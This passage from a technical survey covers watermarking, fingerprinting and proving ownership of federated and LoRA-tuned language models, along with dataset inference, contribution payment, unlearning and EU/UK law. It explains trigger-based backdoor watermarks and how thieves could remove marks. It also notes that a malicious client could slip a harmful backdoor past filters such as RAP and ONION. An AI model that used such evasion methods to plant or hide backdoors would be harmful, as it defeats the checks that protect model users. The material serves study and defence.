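| I helped to train it | A single hospital | That hospital's own mark in the shared model |
| This client leaked it | Whoever handed out the copies | A different mark in each client's copy |

### Watermarks and fingerprints

An owner can put a watermark in a model's weights or in its behaviour. Reading a mark in the weights requires a copy of the suspect model, because the owner has to run a calculation on its parameters. A mark in the behaviour is a backdoor with a harmless purpose. The owner chooses secret triggers and the unusual answers the model gives to them, and can check for the mark by querying the suspect model through an online service.

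A fingerprint is usually a trait the model already has, such as its typical answers to certain questions, so taking one doesn't change the model. Dai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, point out that a fingerprint can show which family a model belongs to but can't distinguish a stolen copy from a licensed one. In their tests on six language models, three of the four methods that use the model's weights separated derived models from unrelated ones almost perfectly, but most of the methods that rely on queries did little better than guessing.

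Fingerprints also exist for federated models. In *FedRight* (2023), the server generates special inputs and trains a detector to recognise the shared model's answers to them. If the detector also recognises a suspect model's answers often enough, the owner claims that model. *VeriDIP* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses what a model has memorised about its training data as the fingerprint. It reports that this works about as well on differentially private models that remain useful, but it tests only image and tabular data. If the hospitals used this method, they would depend on the leakage they are trying to reduce.

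### Early federated schemes

The slides *SRDS2021 WAFFLE* (2022) explain that the usual way to plant a trigger mark is to give some examples wrong labels and train on them along with the normal data. This requires access to the training data, which a federated server doesn't have. In WAFFLE, the server embeds a trigger mark in the shared model without that access. The mark supports an ownership claim by the vendor, but it gives the hospitals no evidence for a claim of their own.

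Li, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *FedIPR*, let each client embed a private mark during its local training. Client $k$ minimises

$$L_k = L_{D_k} + \alpha_k L_{T_k} + \beta_k L_{B_k},$$

where $L_{D_k}$ is the error on its own data, $L_{T_k}$ the error on its triggers and $L_{B_k}$ a penalty for wrong bits in its weight mark. A client that doesn't want one of the marks sets $\alpha_k$ or $\beta_k$ to zero.

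The weight mark is in the scale parameters of the model's normalisation layers, which stretch or shrink its internal signals. The client keeps a secret matrix and a secret string of bits, each written as $t_j = +1$ or $-1$. Multiplying the scale parameters by the matrix gives one number $b_j$ per bit, whose sign is the bit that the owner reads. The penalty is

$$L_{B_k} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \max(\mu - b_j t_j,\, 0).$$

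With a margin $\mu$ of 0.5 and a target of +1, a reading of 0.8 gives a loss of 0, a reading of 0.2 gives 0.3 and a reading of −0.4 gives 0.9. Training therefore pushes each reading to the correct side of zero and at least $\mu$ away from it.

Several clients' marks can conflict. If two hospitals used the same matrix with opposite bits, no set of weights could satisfy both. With different matrices, the limit depends on the number of scale parameters available, $M$. Li and colleagues prove that if $K$ clients embed $N$ bits each and $KN \le M$, some set of weights carries every bit correctly, provided the clients' matrices don't duplicate one another. If $KN > M$, some set of weights gets at least this share right:

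$$\frac{M + \tfrac{1}{2}(KN - M)}{KN} = \frac{KN + M}{2KN}.$$

The weights can satisfy $M$ of the bits exactly and at least half of the rest. If ten clients have 100 bits each and there are 600 parameters in total, at least 80% of the bits would be correct.

Five hospitals with 64 bits each need only 320 parameters. DistilBERT, a small language model, has 2,304 suitable ones in the layers that Li and colleagues use. But the theorem guarantees only that such weights exist, and training might not find them or might reduce the model's accuracy. *Towards Practical Watermark for Deep Neural Networks in Federated Learning* (2021) defines capacity more practically, as the number of marks a model can hold before its performance drops by a set amount. Ordinary LoRA also freezes the normalisation layers, so the hospitals would have to unfreeze them or put the marks elsewhere.

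*Shared DNN Model Ownership Verification in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2023) proposes joint marks for all the owners instead of a private mark for each. Joint marks suit an ownership claim by the whole consortium better than a claim by one member, such as a hospital.

A leak can be traced only if the clients' copies of the model differ. DUW gives each client's copy a distinct key, so the key in a leaked model points to the client that received it. *FedTracker* (2022) combines tracing with proof of ownership. *Watermarking Protocol for Deep Neural Network Ownership Regulation in Federated Learning* (Li, Wang and Liew, 2022) presents Merkle-Sign, a protocol that should let each contributor verify its own ownership claim and trace leaks without relying on the others.

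### The chance of a false match

An unrelated model will match some of the bits by luck. Suppose the owner chose 64 bits at random and claims any model that matches at least 56 of them. If each bit of an unrelated model matches with probability one half, the chance of a false claim is

$$\sum_{i=56}^{64} \binom{64}{i} \frac{1}{2^{64}} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-10},$$

or about 3 in 10 billion. An owner with five keys who checked a million models would expect 0.0014 false matches.

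This calculation assumes that the bits match independently. If the extraction method made bits agree in pairs, there would be only 32 independent bits, and the owner would be requiring 28 of them to match. The chance of a false match would then be about 1 in 100,000, and the same five million checks would produce about 48 false matches. An owner can test the assumption by reading the mark from many models known to be unrelated.

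The owner must also have fixed the key before seeing the suspect model. Otherwise, anyone could take a finished model, pick a random matrix, read off the bits it gives, and claim them as their watermark, and all 64 bits would match.

### Marks for LoRA and language models

*LoRAGuard* (Lv, Xiahou and colleagues, 2025) watermarks the LoRA matrices. People often combine several LoRAs made for the same base model, which weakens an ordinary trigger watermark, or subtract one to remove a skill, which nearly erases the watermark. LoRAGuard therefore contains two watermarks, one for when the LoRA is added and one for when it is subtracted. The owner trains them alongside a changing selection of other LoRAs to prepare them for being combined.

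Lv and colleagues tested LoRAGuard on the language model Flan-T5-large, which classified film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger "rdc" makes the model answer "negative". With three other LoRAs mixed in, both watermarks worked every time. With nine, one still worked every time and the other 68% of the time, while accuracy at classifying reviews fell to 59%. Since the task has only two answers, 68% is not far above guessing, and the owner would need many queries to make a convincing case.

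SEAL marks the whole language model instead. It hides each bit in a fact the model already knows:

1. The owner picks a fact that the model gets right with high confidence, such as that Paris is the capital of France.
2. It draws two random directions at right angles, one for a 0 and one for a 1.
3. It edits the weights so that the model's internal representation of "Paris" leans towards the direction for the chosen bit, while the answer remains "France".
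4. To read the bit, it checks which of the two directions the representation is closer to.

A thief must preserve a model's knowledge to keep it useful, and Dai and colleagues argue that doing so also preserves the watermark. An owner who can't access the weights can check for the watermark by looking for small shifts in the model's scores for selected tokens. This check requires the service to reveal those scores, which also helps anyone trying to copy the model's last layer.

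Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subspace Watermarking for Large Language Models*, look for directions in the model's internal representation that matter to its predictions but that compression barely disturbs. They score a direction $u$ by

$$\lambda = \frac{u^{\top} F u}{u^{\top} C u},$$

where $F$ measures how strongly the model's error responds to changes along $u$, and $C$ how much typical compression moves the representation along it. They skip the directions with the highest scores, because changing those damages the model, and put the mark in the next best. Reading it requires the weights.

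The table gives the share of bits the owner could still read after each change to the model. For LoRAGuard, it gives the share of triggers that still worked. SEAL's figures are its worst averages across marks of 64 to 512 bits.

| Mark | Fine-tuning | Pruning | Quantisation | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAGuard, by queries | Still detectable | Over 80% after pruning 90% of values | Not tested | About 100% with three other LoRAs |
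| SEAL, from the weights | 99.4% | Not tested | 99.6% | 99% |
| SEAL, by queries | 98.5% | Not tested | 99.6% | 95.9% |
| Functional subspace, from the weights | 87.5–100% | 87.5–100% | 87.5–100% | Not tested |

Pruning sets the smallest weights to zero, and quantisation stores the weights with less precision. None of the three methods was tested in federated training. SEAL's test with LoRA fine-tuning is the closest to the hospitals' situation, since the vendor could mark its base model before sending it out. A hospital that marked its own LoRA update would face harder conditions than those in LoRAGuard's tests, because the server averages the update with four others. In Lv and colleagues' experiments on Flan-T5, the marks became less reliable when the marked LoRA had a lower weight in the mixture.

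Some of these results are weaker than they look. Ding and colleagues' percentages are all multiples of 12.5, which suggests a mark of eight bits. An unrelated model would match at least seven of eight bits 3.5% of the time, which is far too often to support an accusation. Marks of 32 and 64 bits damaged the model badly, raising its perplexity above 150. The paper's continuous detection score gives stronger evidence, but LoRA fine-tuning reduced it from 3.75 to 0.66 on one DeepSeek model, just under the threshold of about 0.69 implied by the paper's strictest test.

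SEAL's merging test was mild, because it mixed 70% of the marked model with 30% of a fine-tuned version of the same model, which presumably carried the mark too. Its distillation test trained an already marked model on another model's answers, so it doesn't show whether the mark would pass to a new model trained on the marked model's answers. A 64-bit mark also changed scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by an average of 4.5 points, although the paper calls the effect negligible.

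Dai and colleagues recommend claiming ownership only if every bit matches. But when they read the 64 bits through queries, they got one bit wrong on each of three of the five fine-tuned models, so this rule would have rejected three true claims. Allowing one wrong bit would have accepted them, and the chance of a false match would still be only about 4 in a billion billion.

### Thieves who remove or add marks

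A thief can sometimes erase a watermark in a model's weights by making changes that cancel each other out, like those that protect the stages in sharded training. FedIPR reads its watermark from the scale parameters of the normalisation layers. A thief can change these parameters and adjust the next layer to compensate, so the model works as before. Li and colleagues tested removal by fine-tuning and pruning, and report that the chance of a coincidental match stayed below 3 in a million billion, but neither attack makes these compensating changes.

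LoRA has the same weakness, because a thief can change $B$ and $A$ in this way without changing their product. The owner should therefore read the mark from $BA$, not from the separate matrices. SEAL and the method of Ding and colleagues read internal representations, which a thief could rotate in one layer and back in the next. Neither paper's main tests include such an attack. Trigger marks would survive it, because the model's answers stay the same.

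A thief can also leave the vendor's mark in place and add a second one. The vendor could then produce an older copy that contains only its own mark, which the thief could not do. But this defence fails if the thief chose a key to fit the stolen model, because the same key would also find the thief's mark in the vendor's older copy. *DeepIPR* makes false claims harder with "passports", secret values that the network needs to perform well. A claimant then has to show both that the bits match and that the model works properly with the claimant's passport. For most other marks, the vendor needs proof of when it chose its key.

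### Clients who pool their copies

Tracing is harder when clients collude. Suppose each hospital's copy has its own random 64-bit mark in the same places, and two hospitals average their copies before leaking the result. The roughly 32 bits on which their marks agree survive. The other 32 cancel out, so the vendor reads roughly random values there. Each of the two hospitals matches about 48 of the 64 bits, so both would usually fall below a threshold of 56 matching bits.

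An innocent hospital matches 32 bits on average and reaches 48 only about 4 times in 100,000. The vendor could lower its threshold to 48, but it would miss each guilty hospital about half the time. Longer marks separate the two groups better: with 256 bits, a guilty hospital would match about 192 and an innocent one about 128, and these counts would typically vary by only 8.

Hospitals that compare their copies can also find the marks by looking for weights that differ. They could then overwrite those weights with random values instead of averaging the copies. The experiments on LoRAGuard, SEAL and Ding and colleagues' method don't test attacks that pool copies.

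### Conflicts with other defences

The hospitals can compare checksums to detect whether the vendor has sent one of them an altered model. Leak tracing conflicts with this check because it gives each hospital's copy a different mark, so the checksums would never match. The vendor could mark only the final copies, after training, but then it couldn't trace a leak of an earlier version.

A trigger mark also looks like an attack. If the hospitals remove backdoors from the shared model, they may delete each other's marks, and a robust aggregation rule such as Krum discards a hospital's mark for the round whenever it discards that hospital's update. A thief can also filter suspicious words out of queries so that the owner's triggers never reach the model. Lv and colleagues tried two such filters, RAP and ONION, and found that when the filters rarely flagged normal text, they missed most of LoRAGuard's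 triggers. This helps owners, but a malicious client could hide a harmful backdoor in the same way.

Differential privacy sets a stricter limit, because client-level protection hides whether a given hospital took part, which is what the hospital's mark is meant to prove. A model trained without the hospital would match its 64-bit mark with a probability of about 3 in 10 billion. A model trained with the hospital can match with at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times that probability, plus $\delta$. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, the mark would work at most about once in a million times. For it to work half the time, epsilon would have to be above 21, which gives hardly any protection.

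Record-level protection restricts watermarking less. The penalty term that embeds FedIPR's mark in the weights depends on the hospital's secret key, not its notes, so the hospital can add that part of its update after the noise without exposing any patient. The noise can still flip bits of the mark, and Li and colleagues found that it lowered detection to varying degrees. The vendor can avoid this problem by marking the model after all the noise has been added.

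### What a mark proves to a court

Li, Wang and Liew (2021), in *Regulating Ownership Verification for Deep Neural Networks*, observe that most research deals with embedding marks and neglects the procedure for proving ownership with them. A workable procedure for the vendor could be simple:

1. Before releasing the model, the vendor picks a random key and random bits, and gives a registry a checksum of both.
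2. The registry records the date. It can't work out the key from the checksum.
3. In a dispute, the vendor shows the key to an independent expert, who confirms the checksum and reads the mark from the suspect model.

The court has to trust the registry's dates and its count of the keys each party registered. Someone who registered 3.6 billion random keys would expect one of them to match any given model. Phan, Dang and colleagues (2026) similarly report in *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* that accepting more keys can raise the rate of false alarms for watermarks in generated text. They add that a legal accusation needs stronger evidence than an internal warning does.

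Showing the key to an expert is risky because anyone who learns it can remove the mark. If the vendor keeps the key and runs the test itself, the court has to trust the vendor's result. *FedZKP* (2023) proposes using zero-knowledge proofs to avoid both problems.

Even a perfect match proves only that the suspect model descends from a marked one. Whether the competitor had permission to use it depends on licences and contracts. Tracing a leak is also uncertain because the vendor holds every hospital's marked copy. If the vendor leaked the third hospital's copy, or an intruder stole it from the vendor, the mark would still point to the third hospital. To prevent this, a program in trusted hardware could mark each copy and encrypt it for the hospital receiving it, so that the vendor never holds a readable marked copy.

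A hospital's own watermark does not prove that the hospital trained the model on clinical notes. Li and colleagues suggest that FedIPR can expose free riders, because clients that send back old weights or random noise leave no watermark in the model. But embedding a watermark requires no clinical notes, so a hospital could train on its watermark alone, contribute nothing else, and still show the court a perfect match.

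## What data contributors can claim and enforce

A data contributor, such as a hospital, has four separate interests: keeping its data confidential, showing that it contributed, being paid, and being able to withdraw its data. Federated learning is designed to serve only the first, and does so only partly. A hospital's watermark in the shared model can help show that it contributed, but doesn't give it a right to payment or to withdraw its data.

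| Interest | What ordinary federated learning provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The notes stay on site | Protection against leaks from updates and from the model |
| Proof that a model used the data | Server logs, which cover this federation only | Evidence from the suspect model itself |
| A share in the result | A copy of the shared model | A measure of each contribution and an agreed price |
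| Withdrawal | A hospital can stop sending updates | A way to remove what it has already contributed |

### Testing whether a model used the data

Suppose the vendor sells a second clinical model and says it never trained that one on the hospitals' notes. Membership inference on single notes would settle little. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) cites earlier research in which its accuracy fell towards random guessing as the training set grew. Dataset inference instead combines weak signals from many records. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) assumes that a trusted arbiter, such as a law enforcement agency, can see the suspect model's probabilities and runs the test:

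1. The hospital supplies notes that it thinks the model used, and similar notes that the model can't have seen.
2. The arbiter computes several scores for each note that tend to differ for training text, such as how probable the model finds it.
3. On part of the notes, it learns which combination of scores best separates the two sets.
4. On the rest, it tests whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain.

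Suppose training shifts a note's score by a tenth of a standard deviation. With ten notes in each set, the random error in the difference is 0.45 standard deviations, which hides the shift. With 1,000 notes in each set, the error falls to 0.045, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 1.3% of the time.

But the test also picks up any other systematic difference between the two sets. If the unseen notes are a year newer and mention a new drug, a gap appears even if the model saw neither set. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), researchers randomly split one author's blog posts on similar topics and fine-tuned a model on one part. The test still wrongly indicated that the model had trained on posts it had never seen. The researchers propose generating synthetic text for the comparison set instead.

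*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) compared several methods for detecting whether a model had trained on particular texts, including one that uses synthetic text. Just over 60% of the outcomes were correct. One set of posts that the model had not trained on gave a p-value of 0.007, far below the 0.1 threshold for claiming use. The original method worked in a controlled setting but became unreliable when the comparison texts no longer matched the suspect ones.

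Other versions need less access to the model. The method in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* uses only the model's answers. When training data and unused data came from the same distribution, it wrongly flagged two or three of 20 unused datasets as training data. It also becomes unreliable if the model trained on less than half of the disputed data. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) briefly fine-tunes the suspect model on some of the disputed text, then compares its outputs on that text and on text it has not seen. This requires a service that lets customers fine-tune the model.

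A false-alarm rate of 10 to 15% is too high for an accusation. The hospitals can run a more reliable test than most authors can, because they can set notes aside before training starts. They should set aside the notes of randomly chosen patients rather than randomly chosen notes, because one patient's notes resemble each other and counting them separately makes the result look more certain than it is. They should also run the test on models known not to have been trained on their notes, to measure its false-alarm rate.

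### Marking the text before training

A data mark avoids the need for matching notes. The hospital generates 1,000 random strings, inserts one into many of its notes, and keeps the other 999 secret and unused. Later it measures the probability that the suspect model assigns to each string. If the model was not trained on the notes, the inserted string is no more likely than any other to rank first, so the chance of a false match is exactly one in 1,000. Adding more unused strings would lower that chance.

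Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) proposed this kind of test in *Proving Membership in LLM Pretraining Data via Data Watermarks*. They tried it on long codes that already occurred in the training data of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, and could reliably detect codes that occurred at least 90 times.

A string used to mark data depends on the model memorising it, so steps that reduce memorisation can also hide the mark. Low-rank LoRA weakens the mark, and removing duplicates may delete it. A vendor that found the string could also remove it before training. In clinical notes, the string must not look like a dose or a test result, or the model may learn something false.

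### Measuring each hospital's contribution

Payment by number of notes would reward a hospital for quantity even if its notes added nothing new. The Shapley value, from game theory, instead measures how much the result improves when a participant joins, averaged over every order in which the participants could join. If $v(S)$ is the performance gain from training with group $S$, and $N$ is the set of all $n$ participants, then participant $i$ receives

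$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

In a hypothetical example with three hospitals, A and B have similar patients and C is a small children's clinic. Training with A alone improves the model by 10 points, with B alone by 8, and with C alone by 4. Training with A and B improves it by 12, with A and C by 15, with B and C by 13, and with all three by 18.

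| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| B, C, A | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| C, A, B | 11 | 3 | 4 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 7.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |

The averages add up to 18. C receives almost as much as B, although C's notes alone are worth half as much as B's, because B's notes largely repeat A's.

The exact calculation requires a trained model for every possible group of clients. Three hospitals need seven models and five need 31, which is feasible with LoRA, but 100 clients would need about $10^{30}$. Larger federations can sample a few hundred joining orders at random, or approximate each group's model by averaging the updates its members have already sent. Averaging avoids retraining but requires the individual updates, or at least their sum for each group. If two groups differ by one hospital,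 subtracting their sums reveals that hospital's update, which defeats secure aggregation unless the calculation runs in trusted hardware.

Participants can also game the Shapley value. If A registers a second client that holds a copy of its notes, the model doesn't improve, but A's two clients together receive 8.3 points instead of 7.5. B falls from 5.5 points to 4.5, while C rises slightly from 5.0 to 5.2. The scores also depend on the test notes. A test set with no notes on children would make C look worthless, and a hospital that knew the test notes could train on them.

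Whether the vendor counts as a participant matters even more. The system doesn't work without the vendor's pretrained model, so any group that excludes the vendor has a value of zero. If the vendor is included on those terms, it receives 9.7 of the 18 points and the three hospitals share 8.3. Whether this split is fair can't be settled mathematically, so the parties have to agree on that before they see the results.

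### Removing a hospital's influence

A hospital that leaves the federation may want the influence of its notes removed from the model. Deleting the notes from its own machines doesn't change the shared weights. The server can't simply subtract the hospital's past updates either, because the other hospitals computed their later updates from weights that already included them.

Subtracting a hospital's updates from a shared model can leave a different result from training without that hospital. Consider a model with a single weight, which training moves towards 10 on hospital A's notes and towards 0 on hospital B's. In each round, each hospital moves the weight half of the remaining way, and the two results are averaged. Starting from 0, A returns 5 and B returns 0, so the average is 2.5. In the next round, A returns 6.25 and B returns 1.25, so the average is 3.75. A's two updates were 5 and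 3.75, and half of each went into the average, a total of 4.375. Subtracting this leaves −0.625, whereas training on B's notes alone would have left the weight at 0. The difference comes from B's second update, which partly reversed A's first one and remains in the model after A's updates are subtracted.

Retraining from the vendor's original weights without the departing hospital removes that hospital's influence exactly. For five hospitals using LoRA, this takes about as much compute as the first training run, so it is the sensible choice if departures are rare. Repeating federated pretraining takes far more compute.

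Federated unlearning aims to approximate the model that retraining without the departing client's data would produce, but with less work. In one approach, the server stores every client's updates and replays the training without the departing client, while the remaining clients correct each step with a little new training. In another, the departing client trains in reverse to raise the model's error on its own data, within limits, and the remaining clients then repair the damage. Storing clients' updates creates a privacy risk, and secure aggregation prevents the server from collecting them individually. Reverse training also gives the departing client a chance to sabotage the model.

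The best check is to compare the result with a model that the parties retrained without the hospital, at least in a small trial. The two models should perform alike on the remaining hospitals' notes and leak equally little about the removed notes. If the hospital set notes aside before training, it can also run dataset inference again. The model should no longer respond differently to the hospital's training notes than to the notes it set aside. As with a privacy audit, passing the test doesn't prove that no traces of the removed notes remain.

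Unlearning can also expose the notes it removes. The other hospitals have the model from before and after unlearning, and the differences between the two versions mostly reflect what the departing hospital contributed. They can also keep using the old version unless a contract requires them to delete it.

### Keeping each contribution in its own module

Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, avoid the removal problem by never averaging the contributions. They use a mixture of experts, a design in which each layer contains several parallel modules and a router chooses which of them process each token. The method works as follows:

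1. Every data owner starts from the same public model, which here has 7 billion parameters.
2. The owner copies the feedforward part of each layer, which processes tokens one at a time, and trains only this copy and a short router vector. The public model stays frozen beside it, so modules trained separately all learn to work with the same partner.
3. Each owner hands over its finished module. The builder places the modules side by side and stacks the router vectors into one router.
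4. The router compares each token with the vectors and activates the modules that match best.

To withdraw an owner's data, the builder deletes its module and router vector. No other module has trained on that data.

Shi and colleagues tested this with public web text and seven datasets that stood in for private ones, such as news, code and mathematics. The combined model had 37 billion parameters and used 20 billion at a time. It averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model and 47.6 for the best earlier way of combining separately trained models. The paper reports a 41% gain over the public model, but these averages imply 24%. Most of the gain came from code and from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5.

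In a smaller test with four modules, FlexOlmo, which keeps the data apart, scored 47.8. This was lower than the 51.5 scored by a mixture of experts trained on all the pooled data with twice the computing, but higher than the 46.3 scored by one trained on half the data with the same computing as FlexOlmo. Removing the news module from the full model made it worse at writing news and hardly affected its other scores.

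A module can leak its training data while it is in use, even if it can be removed later. Shi and colleagues prompted the model ten times with the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 mathematics documents. It reproduced 0.7% of the documents almost exactly, compared with 1.6% for a separate model trained on the mathematics data and 0.1% for the public model, which had never seen them. At the smallest hospital, 0.7% would be 35 notes. Shi and colleagues consider the 0.7% rate acceptable for some owners but recommend differential privacy for sensitive data.

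Secure aggregation can't hide the modules because they are never summed. Anyone who copied a module before its owner withdrew can keep using it. An optional last step adjusts all the router vectors together on public text that resembles each owner's data, so the vectors that remain after a withdrawal may still reflect the deleted module. Skipping this step avoids the problem and lowers the average score only from 52.4 to 51.3.

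FlexOlmo's size is the main obstacle for the hospitals. Each owner trained its module on 50 billion tokens, while the five hospitals together have about 13 million, assuming 128 tokens per note. Shi and colleagues point to related work in which each contributor has a separate LoRA adapter, which would suit the hospitals better.

### When a model counts as personal data

If the shared model contains personal data, European data protection law applies to the model as well as to the notes. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. Authorities must judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract training data about individuals from it, or that users could obtain such data through their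 questions, even by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

Under this standard, attacks on the finished model provide legal evidence. The opinion lists membership inference, reconstruction and the repetition of training text among the attacks developers should test for. A model would be hard to call anonymous if it could complete half of the patient records repeated in its training data from their opening words. The hospitals would need a legal basis for sharing it with each other, and patients' rights, possibly including erasure, could extend to the weights. The opinion also calls for documentation, so a hospital that has run no tests can't rely on the absence of a known leak.

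### Whether weights contain copies

Contributors may also have a copyright claim over a model that holds a copy of their text. Copyright protects how a text is written, not the facts in it, so a terse clinical note may not qualify, but a hospital's training manual probably would. Two rulings in November 2025 differed on whether a model's weights can count as a copy.

In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* reports that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them when asked simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song are. On 11 November, the court held that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the model (translation from Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025) and that the details of how memorisation works didn't matter. The EU's exception for text and data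 mining, which allows copying for automated analysis, didn't help OpenAI. The court applied it to preparing training data but not to training the model itself, according to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025).

A week earlier, the High Court in London had ruled on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the UK. The court rejected the remaining claim, that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. According to Adde's (2026) summary, the court found on the evidence that the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs.

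The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest, because the facts differed. The model in the Munich case reproduced the works when prompted, whereas the London court found that the model in its case stored none. A contributor whose text the model reproduces is therefore in a much stronger position than one who can show only that the model learned from it.

Neither ruling has settled the matter. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reports that OpenAI has appealed, arguing that its models learn statistical patterns and don't store copies that someone could simply retrieve. The Munich court kept to its view when it decided a case against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a compressed image or music file, which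 is still a copy although it loses detail. In Britain, Getty received permission to appeal, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* gives November 2026 as the date of the Court of Appeal hearing.

The EU's highest court has yet to rule in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, but one of its legal advisers published a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026 (Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). He advised the court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing suggested that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. His provisional view, summarised in Society for Computers & Law's *Advocate General gives opinion on AI chatbots using online news articles*, is that the mining exception generally allows training on protected works unless the owners opt out.

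In federated learning, each hospital copies its own notes on its own machines, so it has no complaint about that step. But if the shared weights contain the hospital's text, the vendor distributes copies of that text whenever it sends out the model, and under the Munich reasoning the vendor would need the hospital's permission.

### Trade secrets and contracts

Trade secret law can protect material that copyright doesn't, including facts, datasets and weights. Under the EU's 2016 Trade Secrets Directive, the information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. Weights shared among five hospitals can still meet these conditions if each hospital has a duty of confidentiality. Publishing the weights ends their secrecy, and probably also the secrecy of any text that others can easily extract from them.

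The directive also lets anyone who lawfully holds a product study and test it, unless a valid duty restricts them. Without such a duty, another hospital could argue that it was free to probe the shared model for its partners' information. The contract should therefore forbid both extraction attacks and training a copy of the model on its outputs.

It is unclear who owns jointly trained weights. Copyright usually requires a human author, but a training program sets the weights' values. If five hospitals train a model together, averaging also mixes their contributions so thoroughly that none of them can identify its own. Even if the law made all five joint owners, they could still disagree about who may sell the model or license it to a competitor.

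Drug companies face the same problem with more money at stake. OpenFold3 is an openly licensed model that predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. In 2025 AbbVie, Johnson & Johnson and other companies began a project to fine-tune it on their confidential structures, using federated software from Apheris. The structures can reveal which diseases and compounds a company is working on, and the other participants are its competitors. OpenFold3's licence permits the project because it lets anyone adapt the model and keep the result private. But it doesn't specify which participants may use the fine-tuned version, or whether a company that leaves may take a copy.

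Both the companies and the hospitals have to answer those questions by contract. The hospitals' agreement would need to specify who may hold and use the weights, how the parties divide any income, and which test notes decide each share. It should also specify whether withdrawal means retraining, unlearning or only an end to new updates, and who has to delete old copies. Lilly's TuneLab has a simpler arrangement that gives access in return for training data.

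A contract binds only those who sign it, so if an outsider steals the shared model, the contributing hospitals have to rely on trade secret law or copyright. They first have to prove that the model is theirs.
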